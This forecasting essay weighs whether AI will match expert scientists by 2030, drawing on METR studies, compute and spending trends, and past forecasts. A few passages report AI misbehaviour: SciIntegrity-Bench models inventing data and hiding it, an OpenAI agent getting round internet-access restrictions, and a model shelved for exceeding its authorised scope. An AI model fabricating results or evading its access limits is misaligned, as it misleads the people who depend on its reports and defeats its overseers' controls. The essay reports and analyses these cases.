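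These weaknesses matter for the time horizon because agents get through long tasks by catching their own errors. In these projects, the agent often had to decide what counted as an error, and its checks contained the same mistakes they were supposed to catch.

But newer agents did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, met 75% of the scientific and completeness conditions, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, met 84%. That is a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds in three months. To have an even chance of meeting all 30 conditions, if they are independent, an agent must meet each about 97.7% of the time, which requires a further gain of 2.1. At the same pace, that would take about a year.

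This is a guess based on two models from one company, and the remaining conditions may be the hardest to meet. But it does show that a score of zero is a poor guide to 2030. On a test that requires everything to be right, a system can improve for years without raising its headline score, then start passing within months.

### Agents working on the same question as researchers

In Lee and colleagues' study, the scientists chose the problems and defined success, so their test is closer to a very long assigned task than to research as a whole. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents more of the work. It used two AI papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. An agent received the research question behind each paper, without the paper or its findings, and had to produce its own. The original authors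 then reviewed the results.

The advantages of this design are that the agent can't have seen the answer in training and that the reviewers have spent months on exactly the same question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that AI research often gives no clear sign of success, so researchers must test promising hypotheses, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches.

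The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the researchers rejected both papers. R&D World reports that nearly every type of failure recurred when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also gave the logs of a pilot run to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to improve the software that guided the agent. It put too much weight on a single sample and swapped one rule of thumb for another without addressing the underlying failures. These were the same problems it was meant to fix. The researchers couldn't agree whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea.

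Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them, and may also have favoured their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, which a careful researcher can usually avoid doing.

That obligation may also explain some of the dishonesty in other studies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SciIntegrity-Bench, a test in which the only honest response is to admit that the task can't be done. Seven leading models broke the rules of research integrity in 34.2% of cases. When data were missing, all seven made up substitutes, differing only in whether they said so. When the testers removed the explicit pressure to finish, far fewer models hid what they had done, but the models still invented data.

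### What the AI Scientist papers show

The best-known attempt to automate whole projects is the AI Scientist, developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI with academic researchers. The system proposes an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. In 2025 a workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference accepted a paper by the system's second version. Stanford HAI describes the paper as the first fully AI-generated one to pass peer review at a workshop. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026.

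Workshops accept more preliminary work than main conferences do, and the paper was one of three that the developers chose to submit. *XScientist* (2026) warns against treating this as an unbiased success rate of one in three. If the system writes many papers and people pick the best, the result depends partly on their judgement.

The first version shows that the number of papers is a weak measure. It turned 51 ideas into 38 finished papers in one area of machine learning, but an automated reviewer gave them an average score of 3.82 on the NeurIPS conference's scale, and none scored above 6. The reviewer itself wasn't very reliable. On 500 real conference papers, its balanced accuracy at telling accepted papers from rejected ones was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

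### Research without an automatic check

AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics show that it can produce new results when a program can verify them. Without such a check, AI systems tend to produce papers faster than anyone can tell whether they are right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no language-model system with an externally validated check within its working loop. The only system that had one, CAMEO, came before language-model agents.

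Models did badly on METR's judgement tasks, which also gave no quick feedback. For example, a model that designs a new AI evaluation gets no error message if the design is pointless. These results fit the failures in the longer projects, where the agents could carry out a plan but were poor judges of whether it was any good.

It's uncertain whether progress in easily checked work will carry over to work that is harder to check. A model that learns to test its code thoroughly may also learn to look for errors in its scientific conclusions, and the rise in honest reporting from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that. But honest reporting is fairly easy to check against a log. It is much harder to check whether a model has chosen a promising question, and these studies contain no comparable evidence of improvement at that.

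### Novices in the laboratory

All of these projects were done on computers. Evidence from physical laboratories is scarcer, and much of it concerns whether AI helps beginners. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

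The groups were almost equal in size, so those percentages amount to about four people against five. With so few successes, even if AI had doubled the number from five to ten, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent experimenters, but it can't rule out a useful benefit.

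The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without specialist training were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult biology experiment when they had AI as when they had only the internet.

These findings may differ because the studies measured different things. A language model can write most of a plan itself, but it can't handle the equipment. A novice with a good plan may still work clumsily, fail to notice that something has gone wrong, or not know what to ask. A plan also only has to seem feasible to an assessor, while a physical experiment can fail at any step.

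Neither result directly shows whether AI has surpassed expert biologists. Studying novices who use AI tests how well it can convey knowledge to someone without practical skill. To test AI's own expertise, researchers could have it direct a trained technician or a robot, then compare the results with those of an experienced scientist directing the same one. Parts of such a system exist. Stanford HAI describes ChemAgents, in which a language model controlled a robotic platform that made chemicals and improved the process, but its summary doesn't compare the system with a chemist.

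### Who discovered the enzyme system

Stanford HAI's report calls the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries short, but credits Google's AI Co-Scientist with validated results in three areas of biomedicine. A later case shows why the list is hard to compile. In September 2026, Reuters reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen group had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

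Both accounts could be true. Claude may have contributed an important step, and the Copenhagen group may have supplied much of what made that step possible. A forecast about expertise needs to account for how much Claude added to what the group already knew, which can't be determined from a claim that it "helped". The studies of open problems are more informative here, despite their flaws, because the researchers recorded what each agent received and produced.

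### How experiments limit the speed of discovery

Even an AI that was better than any scientist at choosing and interpreting experiments would have to wait for their results. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 60 go on experiments and 40 on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI did the second part instantly, the project would still take 60 weeks, so it would be only 1.7 times faster. In general, if experiments take a share f of the time and AI makes everything else s times faster:

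speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

With f = 0.6, doubling the speed of thought makes the project 1.25 times as fast, and thinking ten times as fast makes it 1.56 times as fast. That is already close to the limit of 1.67, which the speed-up cannot exceed however large s is.

AI can raise that limit by reducing the time spent on experiments. If choosing experiments better halved the number needed, the 60 weeks would fall to 30 and the project could be up to 3.3 times faster. Laboratories can also run more experiments at once, and accurate predictions can replace some of them, as AlphaFold's sometimes do. Amodei expects biology to move roughly ten times faster than it does now, which would require cutting experiments from 60 weeks to 10. That is hard to imagine for some experiments, such as clinical trials of new drugs, which take several years.

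The slow pace of experiments limits discovery by human experts as well as by AI. Two scientists who share a laboratory wait equally long for their cells to grow, and the better scientist is the one who picks the more informative experiment and interprets the result correctly. AI could therefore exceed every virologist in expertise while virology advanced less than twice as fast as before. Slow experiments are a good reason to doubt forecasts of a sudden surge in cures by 2030, but they don't show that AI will still know less than human experts.

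However, waiting for experimental results could indirectly delay AI's expertise. A model that learned from the outcomes of 60-week experiments would get only three complete, consecutive rounds of feedback between December 2026 and December 2030, although each round could include many experiments. The wait also affects when anyone could know that AI had passed the experts, because a comparison that requires 60 weeks of laboratory work has to begin by about November 2029 to produce a result before the deadline.

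## Whether the causes of progress can last until 2030

Experiments on living cells can't be sped up much, but AI models have improved through inputs that companies can increase quickly: computing power, the money to buy it, better algorithms and more training data. Extending the trend to December 2030 assumes that these inputs will keep growing or that something else will replace them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues in detail that they can keep growing. It examines computing power, investment, data, chips and electricity separately, and finds no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030.

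### Computing power, chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the computing power used to make a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 for the largest models. At that pace, the largest models of December 2030 would use 256 to 625 times as much as those of December 2026.

Chip supply may not allow training compute to keep growing this fast. The total capacity of the leading AI chips in use grows only about 2.3-fold a year. Training runs have been able to grow faster because a single large run used only about 2.5% of that capacity in 2025. But if training compute grew fivefold a year, one run would need every such chip in the world by about the middle of 2030, or by 2032 if it grew fourfold. Longer training runs would delay that point somewhat, but companies also need chips for experiments and for customers. Unless chip production grows faster, growth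 in training compute will probably have to slow before the deadline or soon after it.

Epoch AI expects the electricity demand of the most advanced AI to grow about 2.1-fold a year, or 19-fold over four years. The largest training runs would then draw gigawatts, close to the average demand of a large city, and companies would probably have to spread them over several sites. AI would still use only 1% or 2% of the world's electricity, so getting enough power to the right places is likely to be harder than generating it.

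Inference is getting cheaper: Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. But harder problems need more compute per attempt, and demand could push prices up. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, relays the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that compute could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years, as demand from AI systems raises chip prices.

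### Whether the money can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that the hardware to train a leading model in 2030 will cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US annual output in 2025. Companies could justify spending this much if their revenue kept tripling every year, and it has since grown faster than that. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

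Part of that acceleration comes from adding together the revenues of two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns 90 and triples every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate can approach the faster company's but not exceed it, and tenfold growth is very hard to sustain.

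Spending cannot keep multiplying for much longer either. If spending of $200 billion in 2030 grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2034, roughly a quarter of US output. Spending would probably not hit this limit until after the deadline, but investors could lose confidence sooner, which Epoch AI counts among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. If AI stopped becoming more useful, companies would also lose the revenue meant to pay for further progress.

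### Better algorithms and tasks that can be graded

Genewein and colleagues put algorithmic improvement at threefold a year, but it may be faster, since they also cite Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold for recent models. Nobody knows how far these savings in compute can go. Epoch AI points to some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find them, so a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute.

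Much of the recent speed-up came from a change in method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI ability and tested each curve on data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

Reasoning models also ease the shortage of training text. The datasets for training general-purpose models had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and good human writing is becoming scarce. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at a problem, so a company can use compute to generate new training material if it can tell the good attempts from the bad ones.

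Even in programming, automatic grading misses a lot. METR's *Notes* describes a check of code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All of the code had passed the benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. A model trained on automatically graded problems learns to pass automatic grading, which may be easier than meeting an expert's standards.

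### Logarithmic returns to compute

Even if compute keeps multiplying, ability need not multiply with it. Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of compute:

ability = a + b × log₂(compute)

Each doubling of compute then adds b points. If b is 5 and compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, ability rises by ten points a year. Going from 64 to 256 units of compute adds as many points as going from 1 to 4, but takes 64 times as much additional compute. Recent years roughly fit this pattern, with inputs growing exponentially while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in close to a straight line.

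If compute doubles once a year instead of twice, the yearly gain halves from ten points to five, even though compute is still growing exponentially. If a chip shortage cut the growth in training compute from 4.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year, the part of the gain that comes from training compute would fall by about 45%.

Toby Ord argues that progress must therefore slow once spending can no longer multiply. He is right on this model, but the size of the slowdown depends on how much of the growth came from spending. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. Together, these multiply effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, by about 11 a year. Spending contributes 38% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

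The table shows what would happen if growth in spending stopped in December 2026. The assumptions are that the present gain of 14 index points a year comes from elevenfold growth in effective compute, that each five-point gain doubles the time horizon, and that the horizon starts at 40 hours.

| What continues | Yearly growth in effective compute | Index points a year | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon in December 2030 |
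|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11-fold | 14 | 4.3 months | 47 working years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 8.7 | 6.9 months | 2.5 working years |
| Hardware, with algorithms improving at half their logarithmic rate | 2.6-fold | 5.5 | 11 months | 5 working months |

The last column combines several rough estimates, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the values. If spending stayed flat, the horizon would still pass one working year in early 2030, but it would fall far short if algorithmic progress also slowed. Ord's argument is therefore decisive for 2030 only if researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, or if growth in the other inputs also fails.

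### METR's study of Anthropic

AI could make up for slower growth in other inputs by doing some of the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen, but that AI is already speeding up the company's work.

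METR tested that claim in an 11-week study, using internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. From Anthropic's internal capability index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi, the public models alone could support a case for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace.

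METR thought the figure might be too high, partly because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam similarly argues that much of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company can double its own pace by catching up without the frontier moving any faster. OpenAI reported a gain of 16.4 points a year on its internal index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the best models, which does not show a doubling. However, METR's average over the whole year could understate the current pace if AI's contribution has been growing.

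It is harder to establish what caused the speed-up than to show that it happened. After ruling out training compute, METR credited AI with most of the acceleration by October 2026, but it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam describes Imas and Garicano as stressing spending and other inputs, and as leaving open how much of the gain came from AI. These positions are partly compatible, because money buys researchers, data and compute for experiments as well as training compute. But they have different implications for 2030, because a gain from spending should fade when spending levels off, while a gain from AI could continue.

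Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling this. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic was about to go public, so it had a reason to welcome a story of rapid progress. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence against exaggeration.

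### Why faster staff do not mean equally fast progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research range from 1.6 to 12 times, largely because they measure different things. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the lowest figure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, based his estimate on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The highest figure comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

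| What became faster | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.6 times |
| An Anthropic researcher's total output thanks to coding agents, spring 2026 | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic staff's productivity with the best internal model, by their own account, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| The rise of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |

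Kwa's estimate is much lower than eight because coding is only part of research. For example, if research output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would only double output. He also has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

METR regards the staff polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects. Even if the figure of 12 were right, overall progress could only about double. If a research project spends 48% of its time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, making everything else 12 times faster makes the whole project only 1.9 times faster.

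### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A single doubling of speed would bring dates forward, but a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next would matter much more. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this process in a July 2026 entry in METR's collection and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

The answer depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes eight months, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new doubling also takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next two take 6.4 and 5.1 months. The intervals keep shrinking, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into 40 months. If each new doubling takes 1.8 times as much work instead, the next two take 9.6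 and 11.5 months, so progress slows down even though AI is still speeding up research.

The model's result is infinite, so the model must fail at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow such growth into an S-shaped curve long before then, though they don't know when. Chips are an obvious source of friction, since a thousand AI researchers with ideas to test would have to share them.

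METR's finding of no significant bottleneck at Anthropic covered only the next 12 months, a quarter of the time until December 2030. METR had little confidence in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

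Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by years. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model that put 99% automation in about 2032. thezvi quotes Todd's later extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027. Kwa's date falls after the 2030 deadline, while Todd's would leave three years for the results to reach other sciences.

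In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting, to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. This meant effective compute growing as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If AI could outperform researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that improvements to models after pretraining were the likeliest source. Some of those forecasters would probably give higher odds now, although the groups were tiny and METR's finding of a doubling at one company is a different quantity.

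### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. In September it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

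Pauses of this length barely affect a four-year forecast. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a 40-hour horizon grows to a working year in December 2028. A two-week pause would delay that date by two weeks at most, since researchers can keep working on other things, and a year-long pause would delay it to December 2029. If the doubling time were 6.9 months, a year-long pause would delay the date from early 2030 to early 2031, past the deadline.

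A pause that long would need several companies to take part, because otherwise rivals would carry on. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Clark describes a statement in which more than 1,300 employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. AP points out that Amodei made his appeal while METR was at Anthropic studying what turned out to be a doubling of the company's pace. Public support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that companies have slowed.

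Long pauses are most likely if AI improves fast enough to cause alarming incidents. It therefore makes more sense to lower the chance of the very earliest dates and leave forecasts of slow progress almost unchanged than to push every date back by the same amount.

Withholding a release has a different effect, because the model exists even though the public can't use it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A chart of public models would make progress look slower than it was, and a later release could then look like a sudden jump. A forecast about what AI can do by December 2030 should count unreleased models, but one about what independent scientists can verify should allow for the delay before release.

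### From AI research to other sciences

AI research is unusually well placed to benefit from AI because its experiments run on computers, often give a measurable result within days, and produce data for training the next model. A company that doubles the pace of this work will get better general-purpose models sooner, and those will help scientists in every field read papers, write code and analyse results.

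AI may progress more slowly in fields that depend on specialised knowledge nobody has recorded yet. Epoch AI warns that shortages of data can hold back particular fields even when compute is plentiful. It expects digital research to advance proportionally more than physical research by 2030. It also notes that any drug approved by 2030 after clinical trials is already in development, so AI's later contributions are unlikely to reach patients by then.

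In virology or RNA biology, faster AI research helps most where progress depends on using existing data better, as it did for protein structure before AlphaFold 2. It helps less where the data don't exist. At its 2024 rate, the Protein Data Bank would add fewer than 500 RNA-only structures by December 2030. Even if AI companies kept doubling the pace of their own research, that would change only if laboratories also found a way to determine the structures faster.

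## How earlier forecasts turned out

Several well-known forecasts about AI and expert work have passed their deadlines and turned out wrong. Some forecasters expected a capability sooner than it arrived, while others gave odds of a few per cent to things that happened within three years.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said people should probably stop training as radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Accounts of the rest of his forecast differ. Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026) says he expected AI to become better at reading scans, and radiologists to stop reading them within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against AI regulation, says he predicted that the profession itself would be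 gone by then. AI could have become better at reading scans without radiologists giving up that work or the profession disappearing, so each prediction should be scored separately.

Radiology has not disappeared as a profession. Siddiqui (2026), in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*, describes growing numbers of scans and a continuing shortage of radiologists. Townhall cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by about 26% over the coming decades. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technologists at 600. Technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, but a shortage of them also suggests strong demand for scans.

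Radiologists still read scans, though increasingly with help from AI. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent cases up the queue, and some that write a preliminary interpretation. Hinton says that about a hundred systems for interpreting scans have US federal approval.

It is harder to say whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists. AI may be ahead on some set tasks, but the number of approved tools isn't evidence that it is better at reading whole scans. Approval for one use, such as finding a particular abnormality, doesn't show that a system can replace a radiologist, who also has to notice problems nobody asked about. Wu also points out that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

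Hinton said in June 2026 that he had been "way early", and gave two reasons. First, AI made reading scans faster and cheaper, so hospitals performed more of them. Second, he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans, but other radiologists also do work such as discussing treatment with patients.

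The first reason depends on more than a fall in cost. Suppose reading makes up 40% of the cost of a scan, and AI cuts reading time by 10%. The scan then costs only 4% less, but hospitals must perform 11% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Few patients or insurers are likely to be that sensitive to price. Faster reading matters more if a shortage of radiologists limits the number of scans, because hospitals can then scan people who were already waiting. The present shortage makes that plausible, although an ageing population would need more scans with or without AI.

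Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on the hardest. His prediction about AI's ability may come true, but long after its deadline. His prediction about the profession failed because, despite his expertise in neural networks, he knew little about what radiologists do.

### AI 2027's first year

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to score because it contains dated numbers. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared those numbers with actual events. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress overall went at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

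The accuracy of individual forecasts varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario's leading company was valued at $500 billion by June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

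The 65% figure also depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, but the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The baseline matters too. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the project's model implied, but at 66% of the pace shown on the graph the project had published, which contained an error.

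In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in what it counted, since it dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The difference matters for dates. The project calculates that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. (An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if the price were losing all its human programmers.)

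The authors graded their own predictions, which is open to question, though they did conclude that progress was behind their schedule. The scenario's timeline was also faster than some of them expected. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, put his median for a slightly stronger milestone at 2030, while the project's model gave December 2028.

By November, the project thought that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam found that the scenario's figure for the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably at OpenAI was more than a hundred times too high. The scenario can look too cautious, slightly early or far too optimistic, depending on the measure.

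### Forecasts that were too cautious

The most striking errors in the other direction were in mathematics. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. According to a comment on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, progress on MATH in the first year was far faster than forecast.

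Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, also made this kind of mistake. The table shows the probabilities they gave to outcomes that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
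|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters score 0.977² ≈ 0.95 and the experts 0.914² ≈ 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would score 0.25.

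An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens, so one bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster was unreasonable, but four such surprises are harder to excuse. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about one in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But better language models helped with all four, so the forecasters probably made one large mistake about the pace of progress rather than four separate ones.

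The forecasters in 2022 had little evidence, but prediction market traders who had much more were also cautious about the Olympiad. At some point after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, these traders put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at 45%. By then, Google DeepMind's systems had already come within a point of a gold medal.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

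This miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. Five correct out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Still, one model had beaten the forecast for the year's best score before the year began.

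Forecasts based on causal models can err in the same direction. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, built an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that the model was close on spending and the price of computing power but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. It assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had based her rate mainly on one paper about an easy task, and had said that she was least sure of this part of the model.

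### Whether tests come early and practice comes late

These cases suggest that AI reaches a given test score sooner than forecasters expect, while professional practice changes later than they expect. Dwarkesh Patel has similarly observed that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. This makes sense, because a company can train a model on problems like those in a test faster than hospitals can change how they work.

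A survey from around the beginning of 2025 allows a better check because it asked the same people about both tests and real-world effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts' reference score is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
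| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The pattern barely shows here. Two test scores were higher than forecast, one was lower and two were almost exactly on target. SWE-bench Verified is a clear counterexample, particularly because *AI 2027* made the same mistake about it. The biggest surprise was revenue, which measures use and was nearly double the forecast. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error, but Epoch AI estimates that forecasters would have predicted only about $19 billion even with a correct figure.

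In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help, which is closer to practical use than to a test score. However, OpenAI set the rating itself, and the rating is weaker evidence than a laboratory trial.

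Some forecasts of pure ability have been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a later model, eight months after the deadline. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was rated "mostly false". Ge and colleagues' sigmoid and AlQuraishi's forecast for protein structure both underestimated progress.

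Whether forecasts overestimated or underestimated AI seems to depend as much on who made them as on what they were about. Superforecasters and general panels of experts have mostly underestimated AI's performance on tests. The survey's respondents came mainly through a newsletter about AI progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were about right on average. *AI 2027* predicted even faster progress, and its SWE-bench forecast was too early. Comparing Hinton's radiology forecast with the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast therefore can't separate the effect of the forecaster from the effect of the subject.

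A comparison within the 2022 tournament avoids this problem, because the same forecasters also answered questions about other technologies, and they expected too much of those. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. So they were not cautious about all technology. They underestimated software and overestimated equipment that has to be built, which fits the difference between answering questions about biology and doing experiments.

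But all of this evidence comes from a small number of hand-picked cases. Hinton's forecast is famous because it failed, while people rarely retell the forecasts from 2016 that came roughly true. Many of the successes on tests have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes would be. Most of the tournament's forecasts are also still open, since only 38 of its 172 questions had an answer when it was scored.

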